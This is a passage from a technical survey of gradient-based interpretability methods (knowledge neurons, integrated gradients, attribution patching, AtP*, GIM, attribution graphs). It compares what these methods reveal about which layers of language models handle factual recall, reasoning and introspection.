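These results show that the selected neurons influence the answers and are fairly specific to a relation. The evidence about which layers recall facts is weaker, because Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank. If BERT retrieved Ireland's capital at the token "Ireland" in an early layer and attention then carried the result to the blank, their method would find the neurons that received the result but miss the ones that retrieved it.

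It is also unclear how closely the scores match the effect of removing a neuron. In the paper's formula, one neuron's value changes while the others keep their actual values, so each score would equal the fall in probability from zeroing that neuron. But the search took only 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, and a separate 20-step path for each prompt and each of BERT-base's 36,864 such neurons would require over six million gradient calculations. The program probably changed many neurons at once, in which case the scores depend on how the method divides credit among them, as in the example with two sufficient neurons.

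Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts. For each selected neuron, they subtracted the old answer's word vector from its column in the second MLP matrix and added eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top choice in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. This is a weak test of whether the selected neurons stored the facts, because any neuron active at the blank would write the new word into the residual stream there, whether or not it had stored the old fact. Most random neurons are probably close to inactive, so editing them would have little effect.

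### The same search on grammar

In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added a control that the original study lacked by applying the same search to grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". If the top layers specifically held facts, the grammar neurons should have been in other layers.

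In BERT they were in the same layers. The search traced the choice between singular and plural determiners to two neurons, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10, counting from 0. It found the plural neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those" and for none paired with "this" or "that". Zeroing that neuron also made "two", "both" and "several" less likely, although the search had used none of these words.

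It also made "scattered" less likely, a word that usually comes before a plural noun but can go with a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of words that tend to occur together, which they don't count as knowledge of either facts or grammar. They also point out that the interventions have weak effects, since zeroing the neurons changed the model's choice between the two determiners in at most 5.2% of cases.

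The neurons may still hold knowledge even though few answers changed. If the model was confident, a 29% fall in an answer's probability will rarely let another word overtake it, and other neurons may hold the same information. But the comparison of layers undermines the claim that the top layers store facts. A simpler explanation for the concentration is that neurons in the last layers are close to the output, so they directly change the probability that the search measures.

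The result is less clear outside BERT, the only model in which Niu and colleagues compared the layer distributions of facts and grammar. In GPT-2, an early model that predicts text from left to right, they found many grammar neurons in layer 0 as well as in the last layers. In LLaMA-2 7B, nearly all were in the last three of 32 layers, but zeroing them had a weaker effect. Niu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the model's size, since each neuron matters less in a larger model.

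### Influencing an answer and storing it

In the product $g \times f$, suppose $f$ is a signal for "Paris" and $g$ is a volume control that acts on every answer the model gives. Integrated gradients credit each with 3, and zeroing either one removes the output, but only $f$ is specific to Paris. A high score or a successful removal therefore supports the claim that a neuron influences an answer, meaning that changing the neuron changes the answer. Neither supports the stronger claim that the neuron stores the fact, meaning that its weights hold information specific to that fact which the model uses to produce it.

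Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, argues that many supposed knowledge neurons act more by strengthening or weakening signals than by storing facts. He studied the MLP in the last of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers and found that 27 of its 3,072 neurons together control whether and how the MLP adjusts the model's prediction, which he calls routing. One group of five of these neurons pushes the output towards common words such as "the" and "and".

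Balogh then ran the knowledge-neuron method on 20 factual prompts and took the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of each 20 belonged to the routing system, compared with about 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, although the answers included cities, a planet and a chemical symbol. A neuron that stored one of these facts shouldn't rank highly for most of the others.

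Zeroing the 20 neurons together raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 prompts, barely changed for two and fell for one. Balogh infers that attention had already delivered the fact to the residual stream and that these neurons were pushing the prediction towards function words. He also copied the neurons' activations from one country's prompt to another's. This never made the model predict the first country's capital, but he tried only five pairs.

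The 8.0-point rise is hard to reconcile with integrated gradients. If a neuron has a positive score when it is varied alone, zeroing it alone must lower the probability. Balogh's list may therefore include neurons with large negative scores, which Dai and colleagues' threshold would have excluded. He may instead have varied the neurons together when scoring them, or the neurons may interact, so that removing all 20 raises the probability even though removing any one would lower it. Balogh doesn't say which of these applies. If negative scores are the explanation, the experiment shows that the last layer contains neurons that strongly suppress factual answers, but it doesn't show the effect of removing the kind of neuron Dai and colleagues selected.

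Independent work gives some support to the finding that the same neurons recur. Four of Balogh's eight neurons (1611, 2044, 2173 and 2910) are also among the GPT-2 neurons that Niu and colleagues found for grammar, using the positive threshold on tasks such as choosing "himself" over "herself" or a singular verb over a plural one. So these four neurons seem to affect many kinds of prediction.

In BERT, by contrast, facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, so a common routing system can't explain Dai and colleagues' results in the same way. Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts. He found nothing like the routing system in GPT-2's other 11 layers, and his prediction that larger models have one in their last layer is untested. His results are compatible with earlier MLPs supplying facts, and he cites research in which middle-layer MLPs promote the correct answer.

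Researchers still use integrated gradients on neurons in newer models. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) keeps both positive and negative scores to separate neurons that help with a task from those that hinder it. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes using integrated gradients to find neurons that respond to the prompt when it contradicts what the model learned in training. It treats gradients as a way to narrow down candidates with little compute, but warns that they don't show whether a component is necessary, because later layers can offset its effect.

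### How the score affects the depth

The choice of output also affects which layers score highest. Dai and colleagues measured the answer's probability, while *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* uses its logarithm. Going from a probability of 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to its logarithm. Going from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 0.7 to the probability and 1.5 to its logarithm. Using the logarithm therefore gives more credit to the components that first make the answer plausible, relative to those that then raise it to a high probability.

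Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, measured the size of this effect without gradients. They added each MLP neuron's output to the residual stream at its layer, decoded the result directly into words, and recorded how much more likely the right answer became. In Llama-7B, which has 32 layers, the top neurons were in layers 23 to 31 when ranked by increase in probability, and in layers 17 to 31 when ranked by increase in log probability. Zeroing the top ten neurons for each question reduced the average probability of the right answer from 21.5% to 10.0% with the probability ranking and to 9.2% with the log probability ranking. Both rankings therefore identify influential neurons, but the layer where recall appears to begin depends on which one is used.

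Yu and Ananiadou also looked for neurons that activate the answer-promoting neurons without promoting the answer themselves. They searched every token of the prompt, including the question's subject, which a search confined to the answer's position would miss. The neurons they found were mostly in shallow and middle layers. Zeroing 1,000 of them for each question reduced the right answer's probability by about 95% in both Llama-7B and GPT2-large, whereas zeroing 1,000 random neurons reduced it by 1.1%.

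Recall of some facts may even depend on a few neurons near the input. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched for neurons that respond consistently to prompts about the same person or thing, and in Qwen2.5-7B it found them in early layers. Suppressing one of these neurons specifically impaired the model's recall of facts about that entity, and activating a single one was often enough to make the model recall them. These neurons may help the model access the facts rather than store them. The results were weaker and less consistent in the other models tested, so it is unclear how general they are.

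These experiments found neurons that matter for facts in early, middle and late layers. Much of this variation comes from differences in the token position, output and kind of influence that each search measured. One search on BERT found most knowledge neurons in the top layers, but that result doesn't describe factual recall in general.

### Scoring a whole chain of reasoning

Reasoning poses a further problem for integrated gradients. A model may write several hundred tokens before its answer, selecting each one from a probability distribution. The correctness of the final answer isn't a smooth function of any activation, so it has no gradient to integrate. A researcher could use the gradient of the written solution's probability instead, but this credits every component that makes the text likely, including those that only supply grammar or copy numbers.

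Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, address this with integrated policy gradient. The method uses the same signal as reinforcement learning, but takes the gradient with respect to activations and never updates the model. The model attempts each problem several times, and a reward function scores the attempts. The score of component $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IPG}_i = \int_0^1 \operatorname{mean}\Big[A \sum_t \frac{\partial \log p_t(\alpha)}{\partial h_{t,i}}\,(h_{t,i}-b_{t,i})\Big]\,d\alpha .$$

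The mean is over the model's attempts at the problem, and the sum is over the tokens $t$ of an attempt. $h_t$ is the model's internal state at the chosen layer, and the baseline $b_t$ is zero. $p_t(\alpha)$ is the probability of the token the model wrote at step $t$, with the internal state set to $b_t+\alpha(h_t-b_t)$. $A$ is the attempt's GRPO advantage, which is positive if the attempt's reward is above the group's average.

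Suppose the model makes two attempts, one right and one wrong, with advantages of 1 and −1. Integrated along the path, one component's contribution to the log probability is 0.3 for the right attempt and 0.1 for the wrong one, so its score is $(0.3-0.1)/2 = 0.1$. Another component contributes 0.3 to both, perhaps because it helps with grammar, so its score is 0. Ordinary integrated gradients on the right attempt alone would give the two components equal scores.

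Li and colleagues show that the scores add up to the difference between the model's expected reward and its expected reward at the baseline, which is a form of completeness. Their proof requires new attempts from the altered model at every point on the path, but the scoring formula, as written, averages over attempts by the original model. GRPO also divides the rewards by their standard deviation. In practice, the scores probably add up to the difference only approximately.

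The components also differ from knowledge neurons, which are entries of the MLP's middle vector. Li and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single coordinate of the residual stream. In models with RMSNorm, like theirs, one can rotate these coordinates and adjust the weights to match without changing any output, so a single coordinate needn't correspond to a unit of the model's computation. They therefore also score the features of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to reconstruct each residual vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. For the smaller of their two main models, the autoencoder uses 32 of 24,576 directions at a time.

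### Layers and interventions

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues scored the components of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, multiplied the highest-scoring ones by a factor above 1 while each model ran, and measured its accuracy. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose most when the multiplied components were in certain middle-to-late layers. Within the selected layers, a small share of the components accounted for much of the components' total score.

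This is limited evidence about depth, because the layer comparison shows where amplifying components helps, which may not be where the model reasons. For the main results, Li and colleagues followed earlier work and chose layers 20 to 26 in Qwen and 22 to 28 in Llama, so those results provide little evidence about the other layers. The table gives accuracy in percent after amplification.

| Model and amplified components | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
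|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, none | 82.4 | 63.0 | 10.0 | 24.8 |
| Qwen, random coordinates | 82.9 | 63.2 | 16.7 | 26.8 |
| Qwen, top coordinates | 84.6 | 65.8 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen, top features | 84.8 | 66.0 | 20.0 | 35.4 |
| Llama, none | 85.9 | 41.8 | 6.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama, random coordinates | 86.2 | 41.4 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| Llama, top coordinates | 87.2 | 42.4 | 13.3 | 27.3 |
| Llama, top features | 87.4 | 44.0 | 20.0 | 29.8 |

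Most of the gains are small. AIME 2024 is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so Qwen's improvement from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers, and random coordinates added two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, random coordinates did slightly better than the top ones in Llama. Qwen's large gain on GPQA depended on a separate model scoring the attempts. When the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, Qwen scored 26.8%, no better than with random coordinates.

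Removing components had a much larger effect. Zeroing the top features reduced accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while zeroing random ones reduced it to 59.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows general instructions, zeroing the top features lowered the score from 12.1 to 10.8, and zeroing random ones lowered it to 9.8. The features therefore matter more for mathematics than for general writing. Part of this difference could come from how the two tests score answers, since one bad step can make a long solution wrong, while a slightly worse essay may still win its comparison.

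Suppressing components also distinguishes good component lists from bad ones better than amplifying them does. Li and colleagues repeated the scoring on GSM8K with random noise as the baseline. Amplifying the resulting components gave 84.0% accuracy, close to the 84.6% with a zero baseline. When they suppressed the components, accuracy stayed at 78% with the noise baseline but fell to between 11% and 21% with a baseline of zero or the average activation. An improvement of a point or two after amplification is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right components.

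Li and colleagues also checked the scores against direct removal. They zeroed random groups of coordinates while Qwen solved problems and collected the groups whose removal did the most damage. These groups included about 30% of the coordinates with the highest integrated policy gradient, compared with 9% of those ranked highest by ordinary integrated gradients and 6% of randomly chosen ones. The new method clearly matches the removal results better, though most of its top coordinates were still outside these groups.

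Many of the same coordinates ranked highly on different datasets. The overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.50 and 0.69 for pairs of reasoning datasets and about 0.1 for randomly chosen coordinates. Coordinates found on MATH-500 also raised Qwen's accuracy on a programming test from 11.6% to 21.3%. Without a new search, coordinates found in Qwen raised the MATH-500 accuracy of a related model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 from 60.6% to 63.8%.

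Li and colleagues take this consistency as a sign of a shared reasoning mechanism. Balogh took a similar pattern, in which the same neurons ranked highly for unrelated facts, as a sign that those neurons don't store any of the facts. The reasoning components could carry out steps that all the problems need, or they could control something more general, such as how closely the model keeps to the problem over a long text. Some of the features are active during calculations like "0.25*80" and others around phrases such as "first step" and "Therefore", but this doesn't show what they contribute.

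These experiments don't separate reasoning from recall, because the comparison task was general instruction-following. Integrated policy gradient could be used for both. If a question has a one-token answer and the reward for getting it right is 1, the expected reward is the probability of the right answer. With attempts drawn from the altered model and no division by the standard deviation, the method reduces to ordinary integrated gradients on that probability, the quantity that Dai and colleagues measured. Researchers could therefore score factual questions and reasoning problems on the same scale at every layer of one model, and check whether removing the components found for one task affects the other task less.

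## Estimating the effect of swapping activations from gradients

Integrated gradients usually compare an activation with zero, whereas activation patching compares it with the same component's activation on a second prompt. Patching every component separately takes a lot of compute when the components are smaller than a whole layer. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these patches from a single backward pass. The estimates can be badly wrong, and the size of the error depends on the task.

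### From a swap to a gradient

Take the earlier pair of prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Let $m$ be the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt. One component has activation $h_C$ on the Colosseum prompt and $h_L$ on the Louvre prompt. Patching replaces $h_C$ with $h_L$, and the component's effect is the fall in $m$:

$$E = m(h_C) - m(h_L).$$

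A first-order Taylor expansion around $h_C$ gives $m(h_L) \approx m(h_C) + (h_L - h_C)\cdot \partial m/\partial h$. Substituting this into the definition of $E$ gives the attribution patching estimate,

$$\hat E = (h_C - h_L)\cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial h}\right|_{h_C} .$$

This is gradient times activation with the Louvre activation as the baseline. Suppose $m$ is 4, and an MLP's output at the landmark's token is (3, 1) on the Colosseum prompt and (1, 2) on the Louvre prompt. The difference is (2, −1). If the gradient is (0.5, −0.5), the estimate is $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$, so swapping in the Louvre output should lower $m$ from 4 to about 2.5. The two prompts must line up token by token, because otherwise some activations have no counterpart.

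Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and an MLP, or 1,056 components in total. Patching them one at a time takes 1,056 runs for each pair of prompts, plus one run on each unaltered prompt. Attribution patching needs only the two unaltered runs and one backward pass. One backward pass also covers the model's 458,752 MLP neurons, whereas patching would need a run for each. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which patching heads and MLPs took between 63,000 and 144,000 forward passes per task, while the gradient estimate took between 100 and 1,000 backward passes.

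### Adding scores within a layer

To get a layer profile, a researcher has to combine the scores of each layer's components. Suppose two layers have these scores on the Colosseum pair:

| Component | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Head B | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| MLP | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2.3 | 0.5 |

Layer 20 ranks first by the plain sum, and layer 10 ranks first by the sum of absolute values. The plain sum roughly estimates the effect of swapping the whole layer, and in layer 10 head B's push towards "Paris" offsets most of head A's push towards "Rome". The sum of absolute values better reflects how much the layer's components do individually. Averaging over many prompts can similarly hide a head that helps on some prompts and hurts on others.

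Adding scores across layers can also count the same effect twice. Suppose an MLP in layer 5 retrieves the city, and it influences the answer only through a head in layer 15 that carries the city to the last token. Swapping the output of either one has the full effect, so each gets the full score and the sum is twice the real effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) states that scores add up to the total effect only over a "complete cut", a set of values through which all the influence must pass and in which no value lies downstream of another. The residual stream at one depth, taken over all tokens, is a complete cut, but the set of all layer outputs isn't, because later layers lie downstream of earlier ones. The scores in a layer profile from attribution patching therefore can't be read as each layer's share of the total effect.

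### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind identified two situations in which attribution patching gives scores that are much too low. Their improved version, AtP*, corrects for both.

Gradients can badly underestimate the effect of a swap when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, because attention weights can saturate just as a single neuron can. The weights come from a softmax, which turns a head's raw scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the first token's score is 8 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. The slope of that weight with respect to the score is only 0.0003. If we swap in a query from another prompt that makes the first token's score 8 lower than the second's, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by $16 \times 0.0003$, or about 0.005, but it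 actually falls by 0.999.

AtP* corrects for this by calculating the head's new attention weights exactly. It puts the swapped query or key through the softmax, then multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of $m$ with respect to the weights. The softmax calculation takes little compute because it doesn't require running the rest of the model. Only the effect of the weights on later computation is still approximate.

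The other situation occurs when a component influences the answer along several paths with opposite signs. A head might raise the score for "Rome" by 2.0 directly, through the residual stream, and lower it by 1.4 indirectly, because its output causes a later layer to suppress the answer. The true effect is 0.6. If the gradient overestimates the suppression as 1.9, the estimated effect is only 0.1, and the head drops far down the ranking.

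To catch such components, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer while letting it pass along the residual stream. It then averages the absolute values of the scores. Suppose the head in the example has ten layers above it and one of them causes all the suppression. Blocking that layer gives a score of 2.0 and blocking any of the other nine gives 0.1, for an average of 0.29. This is nearly three times the original estimate, so a researcher is less likely to overlook the head. But the average no longer estimates the effect of a swap, and taking absolute values removes the sign.

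### When a single swap also misses the component

AtP* tries to approximate activation patching more closely, but this doesn't help when patching a single component has little effect because the rest of the model compensates. Researchers call this self-repair. *GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of it inside attention. For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens with value 1, and a weight of 0 to a third token with value 0, its output is 1. Removing one of the first two tokens from the softmax moves all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed.

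The gradient is zero for the same reason. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight on token $j$, $a_j$ the raw score behind it, and $r_j$ the derivative of the model's output $z$ with respect to $s_j$. The formula of Edin and colleagues for the gradient simplifies to

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j\Big(r_j - \sum_k s_k r_k\Big).$$

The sum is the weighted average of $r$ over all tokens. If every token that receives substantial attention contributes about equally, each $r_j$ is close to this average and the gradient is close to zero. The queries and keys that direct the head to those tokens then receive almost no credit, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

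Edin and colleagues looked for this effect in LLaMA-3.2 1B on a fact-verification dataset. In attention patterns where several tokens contributed substantially, removing the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. They measured the change at the attention step, so compensation elsewhere in the model couldn't affect the result.

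Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), leaves the forward pass alone and changes three rules of the backward pass:

- **Softmax.** The backward pass recalculates the attention weights at a higher temperature, which means dividing the raw scores by a number (2 in their experiments) before the softmax. This spreads attention over more tokens. If the raw scores are 4, 4 and 0 and the values are again 1, 1 and 0, the ordinary gradient for the first token's score is 0.0045. At a temperature of 2 it is 0.015, because the third token now has enough weight to pull the average down.
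- **Normalization.** The backward pass treats the number that layer normalization divides by as a constant.
- **Products.** Where the model multiplies two computed values, such as an attention weight and a value vector, the backward pass halves the gradient. For the earlier product of 2 and 3, halving reduces each factor's credit from the full 6 to 3, which matches integrated gradients along a straight path.

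The normalization rule can both correct scores and introduce errors. Suppose component A adds 3 to the residual stream in the direction of the answer, and component B adds 4 in an unrelated direction at right angles to it. The stream's length is 5, so dividing by the length leaves $3/5 = 0.6$ in the answer's direction. The table compares the scores with the effect of removing each component.

| | Component A | Component B |
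|---|---|---|
| True fall when removed | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| Ordinary gradient times activation | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| With the length held constant | 0.60 | 0 |

B affects the answer only by making the stream longer, so removing B raises the answer's share from 0.6 to 1. Holding the length constant gives A the right score but gives B a score of zero. Someone using this rule to find components that weaken an answer could therefore miss some of them.

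The temperature rule is also a heuristic. In the three-token example, removing the first two tokens together would change the head's output by nearly 1, so 0.015 is still a small score. It may be enough to improve the ranking, though. Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets covering question answering, fact verification, sentiment and hate speech, and found that it ranked components and input tokens more accurately than existing gradient methods. None of those datasets separates factual recall from multi-step reasoning.

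### A benchmark on grammar and arithmetic

Arora and colleagues compared many of these methods on the same tasks, using and extending a public test called the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For each task they had pairs of prompts like the Colosseum and Louvre pair. A method ranks the model's components, and the test keeps the top $k$ at work on the original prompt while replacing all the others with their activations from the altered prompt. If $m_k$ is the resulting score difference between the two answers, the faithfulness of the top $k$ is

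$$\text{Faith}(k) = \frac{m_k - m_0}{m_{\text{all}} - m_0}.$$

Faithfulness is 0 when the test replaces every component and 1 when it replaces none. The main metric, CPR, is the area under the faithfulness curve as the share of kept components goes from 0.1% to 100%. A ranking that restores the full score difference with very few components gets a CPR of about 1. CPR can be higher, because replacing components that favor the wrong answer can make the difference larger than in the intact model. A random ranking gets about 0.25, since its faithfulness typically stays near 0 until half the components are kept and reaches 1 only when all are kept.

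The table gives CPR for Llama-3.1-8B, treating each attention head and each whole MLP as one component. Integrated gradients here average the gradient over blends of the two prompts' inputs. The last column shows the method Arora and colleagues propose, which learns a ranking by repeatedly choosing a random $k$, blending the lower-ranked components towards the altered prompt, and adjusting the ranking to preserve the original answer.

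| Task | Random | Gradient times activation | Integrated gradients | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (four tasks) | 0.21–0.23 | 1.10–1.26 | 1.10–1.27 | 1.12–1.65 |
| Addition | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.89 |
| Months | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.08 | 1.38 |
| Weekdays | 0.18 | 0.14 | 1.15 | 1.56 |
| Hours | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.91 | 1.26 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 0.25 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 3.29 |

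On grammar, the plain gradient estimate is about as good as integrated gradients. On all four arithmetic tasks, the plain estimate is slightly worse than a random ranking, but integrated gradients still work well.

A mostly good ranking can score below random if it puts one indispensable MLP near the bottom, because faithfulness then stays near zero until almost every component is restored. Other results from Arora and colleagues suggest something like this. On the original benchmark tasks, the weak gradient methods disagreed with their method about MLPs but not about attention heads. The gap in CPR also disappears when the components are single MLP neurons at each token instead of whole MLPs. With neurons, the plain estimate scores between 1.00 and 1.60 on arithmetic, and integrated gradients scores between 0.99 and 1.41. Swapping a whole MLP is a much larger change than swapping a neuron,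 and a first-order estimate is least reliable for large changes.

The plain estimate still has trouble with small sets of neurons on arithmetic. Arora and colleagues measure this with a second metric, compactness, which counts how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small sets. On arithmetic, the plain estimate scores 0.27 to 0.38 and integrated gradients scores 0.49 to 0.55. The scores are much closer on grammar, where the plain estimate gets 0.59 to 0.63 and integrated gradients gets 0.66 to 0.69.

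Plain gradients can also fail on tasks other than reasoning. On the original benchmark, they did no better than random for three of four models on a name-completion task that takes no arithmetic. The model has to supply the last word of a sentence saying that John and Mary went somewhere and John gave something to Mary. Results for a single task can change a lot with the setup. On ARC-Easy, the plain estimate scored 0.57 for Llama on the original benchmark's validation questions and 1.18 in the extended test.

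Arora and colleagues describe attribution patching as another name for gradient times activation, yet the validation results list the two separately and give them very different scores on arithmetic. For Llama, attribution patching scores 0.95 on addition and 0.94 on subtraction, while gradient times activation scores 0.26 and 0.30. If the formulas are the same, the implementations must differ in a way that affects the scores. The low scores for gradient times activation may therefore be partly a result of how Arora and colleagues ran it, rather than a limit on any first-order estimate.

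AtP* scored the same 0.95 and 0.94, and on the other tasks with results for both it was within 0.03 of attribution patching, though it takes up to 32 times as many backward passes. GIM did better, averaging 1.31 on the validation tasks, compared with 0.46 for gradient times activation and 1.29 for integrated gradients with 30 steps. It takes only one backward pass per example. An older method, AttnLRP, also halves the gradient at products but doesn't change the softmax temperature, and it averaged 1.32. So the temperature rule may not be why GIM works on these tasks.

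Surprisingly, real activation patching ranked components slightly worse than 10-step integrated gradients on the main test. Putting activations from the altered prompt into the original run, one component at a time, gave an average CPR about 0.15 lower than integrated gradients. The reverse swap did no better than a random ranking. Patching measures each swap exactly, but the benchmark replaces many components together, and their separate effects may not add up to the combined effect. A gradient method that agreed perfectly with single swaps would therefore have the same weakness.

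### Recall and reasoning profiles from the same method

Suppose a researcher uses attribution patching to make one layer profile for factual questions and another for arithmetic. If the estimate is accurate on one task and close to random on the other, the profiles will differ even if the model uses the same layers for both. Dividing one profile by the other removes some of the distortions in weight gradients, but it doesn't remove these errors because they depend on the task. These errors also seem to be concentrated in the MLPs, where many researchers expect to find factual retrieval.

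Arora and colleagues didn't include a plain factual-recall task. ARC-Easy is the nearest, but its questions are multiple-choice and many need some reasoning. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) does test recall, by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complete short factual statements, but it scores input tokens instead of layers. The test erases the highest-ranked tokens and measures how much of the right answer's probability remains, then erases all the other tokens instead and measures it again. A good ranking gives a low figure in the first case and a high one in the second, and the overall score is the difference.

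On these facts, gradient times activation scored 8.7, barely above the 8.6 for a random ranking, while integrated gradients scored 14.6. On questions whose answers appear in an accompanying passage, gradient times activation scored 29.2, compared with 1.8 for random and 61.6 for integrated gradients. So the plain estimate can fail on recall as well as on arithmetic, at least when ranking tokens, but can do much better when the model only has to find the answer in the text.

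Before comparing recall and reasoning, a researcher could check the method on both tasks by ranking the components separately for each and measuring how faithful the two rankings are. The layer profiles should be compared only if both rankings are much more faithful than a random one. Integrated gradients or GIM would be safer than the plain estimate and would take modestly more compute.

### Exact gradients in a substitute model

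All these errors come from nonlinear steps, where the slope at one point doesn't describe a large change. One way to avoid them is to analyze a substitute model in which the nonlinear steps are frozen. Jantsch and colleagues do a version of this by saving the activations from a forward pass, then carrying the vector for the right answer backwards through a linearized copy of the network. Their method scored 28.1 on the factual statements, the highest of the methods they tested.

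Lindsey and colleagues used a more elaborate substitute model to trace the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the MLPs with transcoders, networks trained to reproduce an MLP's output from a small number of active features, many of which have a recognizable meaning. They also fixed the attention weights and normalization factors at the values the original model had computed for this prompt, and added correction terms so that the substitute's output matched the original's exactly.

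With those parts fixed, the input to any feature $t$ is a weighted sum of the activations $a_s$ of earlier features:

$$\text{input}_t = \sum_s w_{ts}\, a_s + \text{(contributions from the prompt's tokens, corrections and constants)}.$$

The gradient of feature $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$ is $w_{ts}$ whatever the activations are, so gradient times activation gives the exact contribution of feature $s$ to that input. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 into a feature that promotes "Austin", it contributes 3 to that feature's input.

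Drawing the largest contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph. For the Dallas prompt, the graph contains the two-step route through Texas and the direct shortcut described earlier. Another path runs from the word "capital" through features that promote the names of capitals. The graph therefore separates recalling that Dallas is in Texas from combining that fact with the request for a capital, which a single score per layer cannot do.

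The arithmetic is exact only for the substitute model. The experiment that replaced Texas with California is therefore important, because it tested one of the graph's paths in the original model. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph shows what attention carried from one token to another but not why the model attended there. Depth is also hard to interpret, because these transcoders let a feature read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the outputs of several later layers.

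### A layer map for reports about internal states

The most detailed recent layer map from activation gradients is of introspection, rather than factual recall or ordinary reasoning. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studies whether Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers, can detect when researchers have altered its activations. The researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream at layer 37 and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. It sometimes answers yes, but never when they inject nothing.

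To find the layers involved, the researchers multiply two gradients for each feature: how fast the feature's activation $A$ changes with the injection strength $\sigma$, and how fast the model's output measure $L$ changes with the feature. Either gradient alone can mislead. A feature may respond strongly to the injection without affecting the answer, or affect the answer without responding to the injection. They then integrate the product from no injection to full strength and divide by the total change in the output:

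$$\text{importance} = \frac{1}{\Delta L}\int_0^{\sigma_{\max}} \frac{\partial L}{\partial A}\,\frac{\partial A}{\partial \sigma}\, d\sigma .$$

If a feature gains 2 units of activation per unit of injection strength and each unit raises the output measure by 0.3, its contribution is 0.6 per unit of strength. Integrating over injection strength avoids the saturation problem, as in integrated gradients.

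The MLP scores, summed over the features in each layer, are highest in layer 45 for nearly all concepts. Layer 38, just after the injection, also scores well for several of them. Among the attention layers, 39 and 61 have notably high scores.

The researchers compared this map with direct interventions. Replacing the output of layer 45's MLP with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop for any layer. This MLP was also the only component whose activations significantly raised detection when copied into a run without an injection. The results therefore matched on which MLP matters most. They matched less well for attention, because removing whole attention layers hardly changed detection, even though layers 39 and 61 had high gradient scores. Other components may compensate for a missing attention layer, or the gradient scores may overestimate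 its importance.

The map can also change while the model's original weights stay the same. The researchers trained a single vector that, when added at layer 29, made the model much better at reporting injections. With the vector added, the main feature in layer 45 became less active, and the attribution moved to layers 58 to 61 for all 28 concepts they examined.

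## What removing layers shows about recall and reasoning

Gradients describe the effects of small changes, so researchers check them against large ones, most directly by removing a layer and testing the model on recall and reasoning. In the models tested so far, mostly open ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mathematics depends heavily on a few particular layers, while removing any single layer after the first few usually leaves factual answers intact. These results alone don't show where either ability is located, because they also depend on how researchers score the answers and how the removal affects the remaining layers.

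### Bypassing a layer

Bypassing a layer gives the next layer inputs unlike those it received in training. For example, without layer 15's usual changes to the residual stream, layer 16 may produce nonsense even on tasks for which layer 15 does nothing specific.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) warns that ablation can create activations that no input would produce, and that setting an output to zero changes the length of the residual stream vector the most. Replacing the output with its average, or with the output from another prompt, keeps activations closer to those the model normally produces. But *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that these methods delete only the information that varies between prompts. If all the prompts are arithmetic problems, the average output still carries the information that the task is arithmetic.

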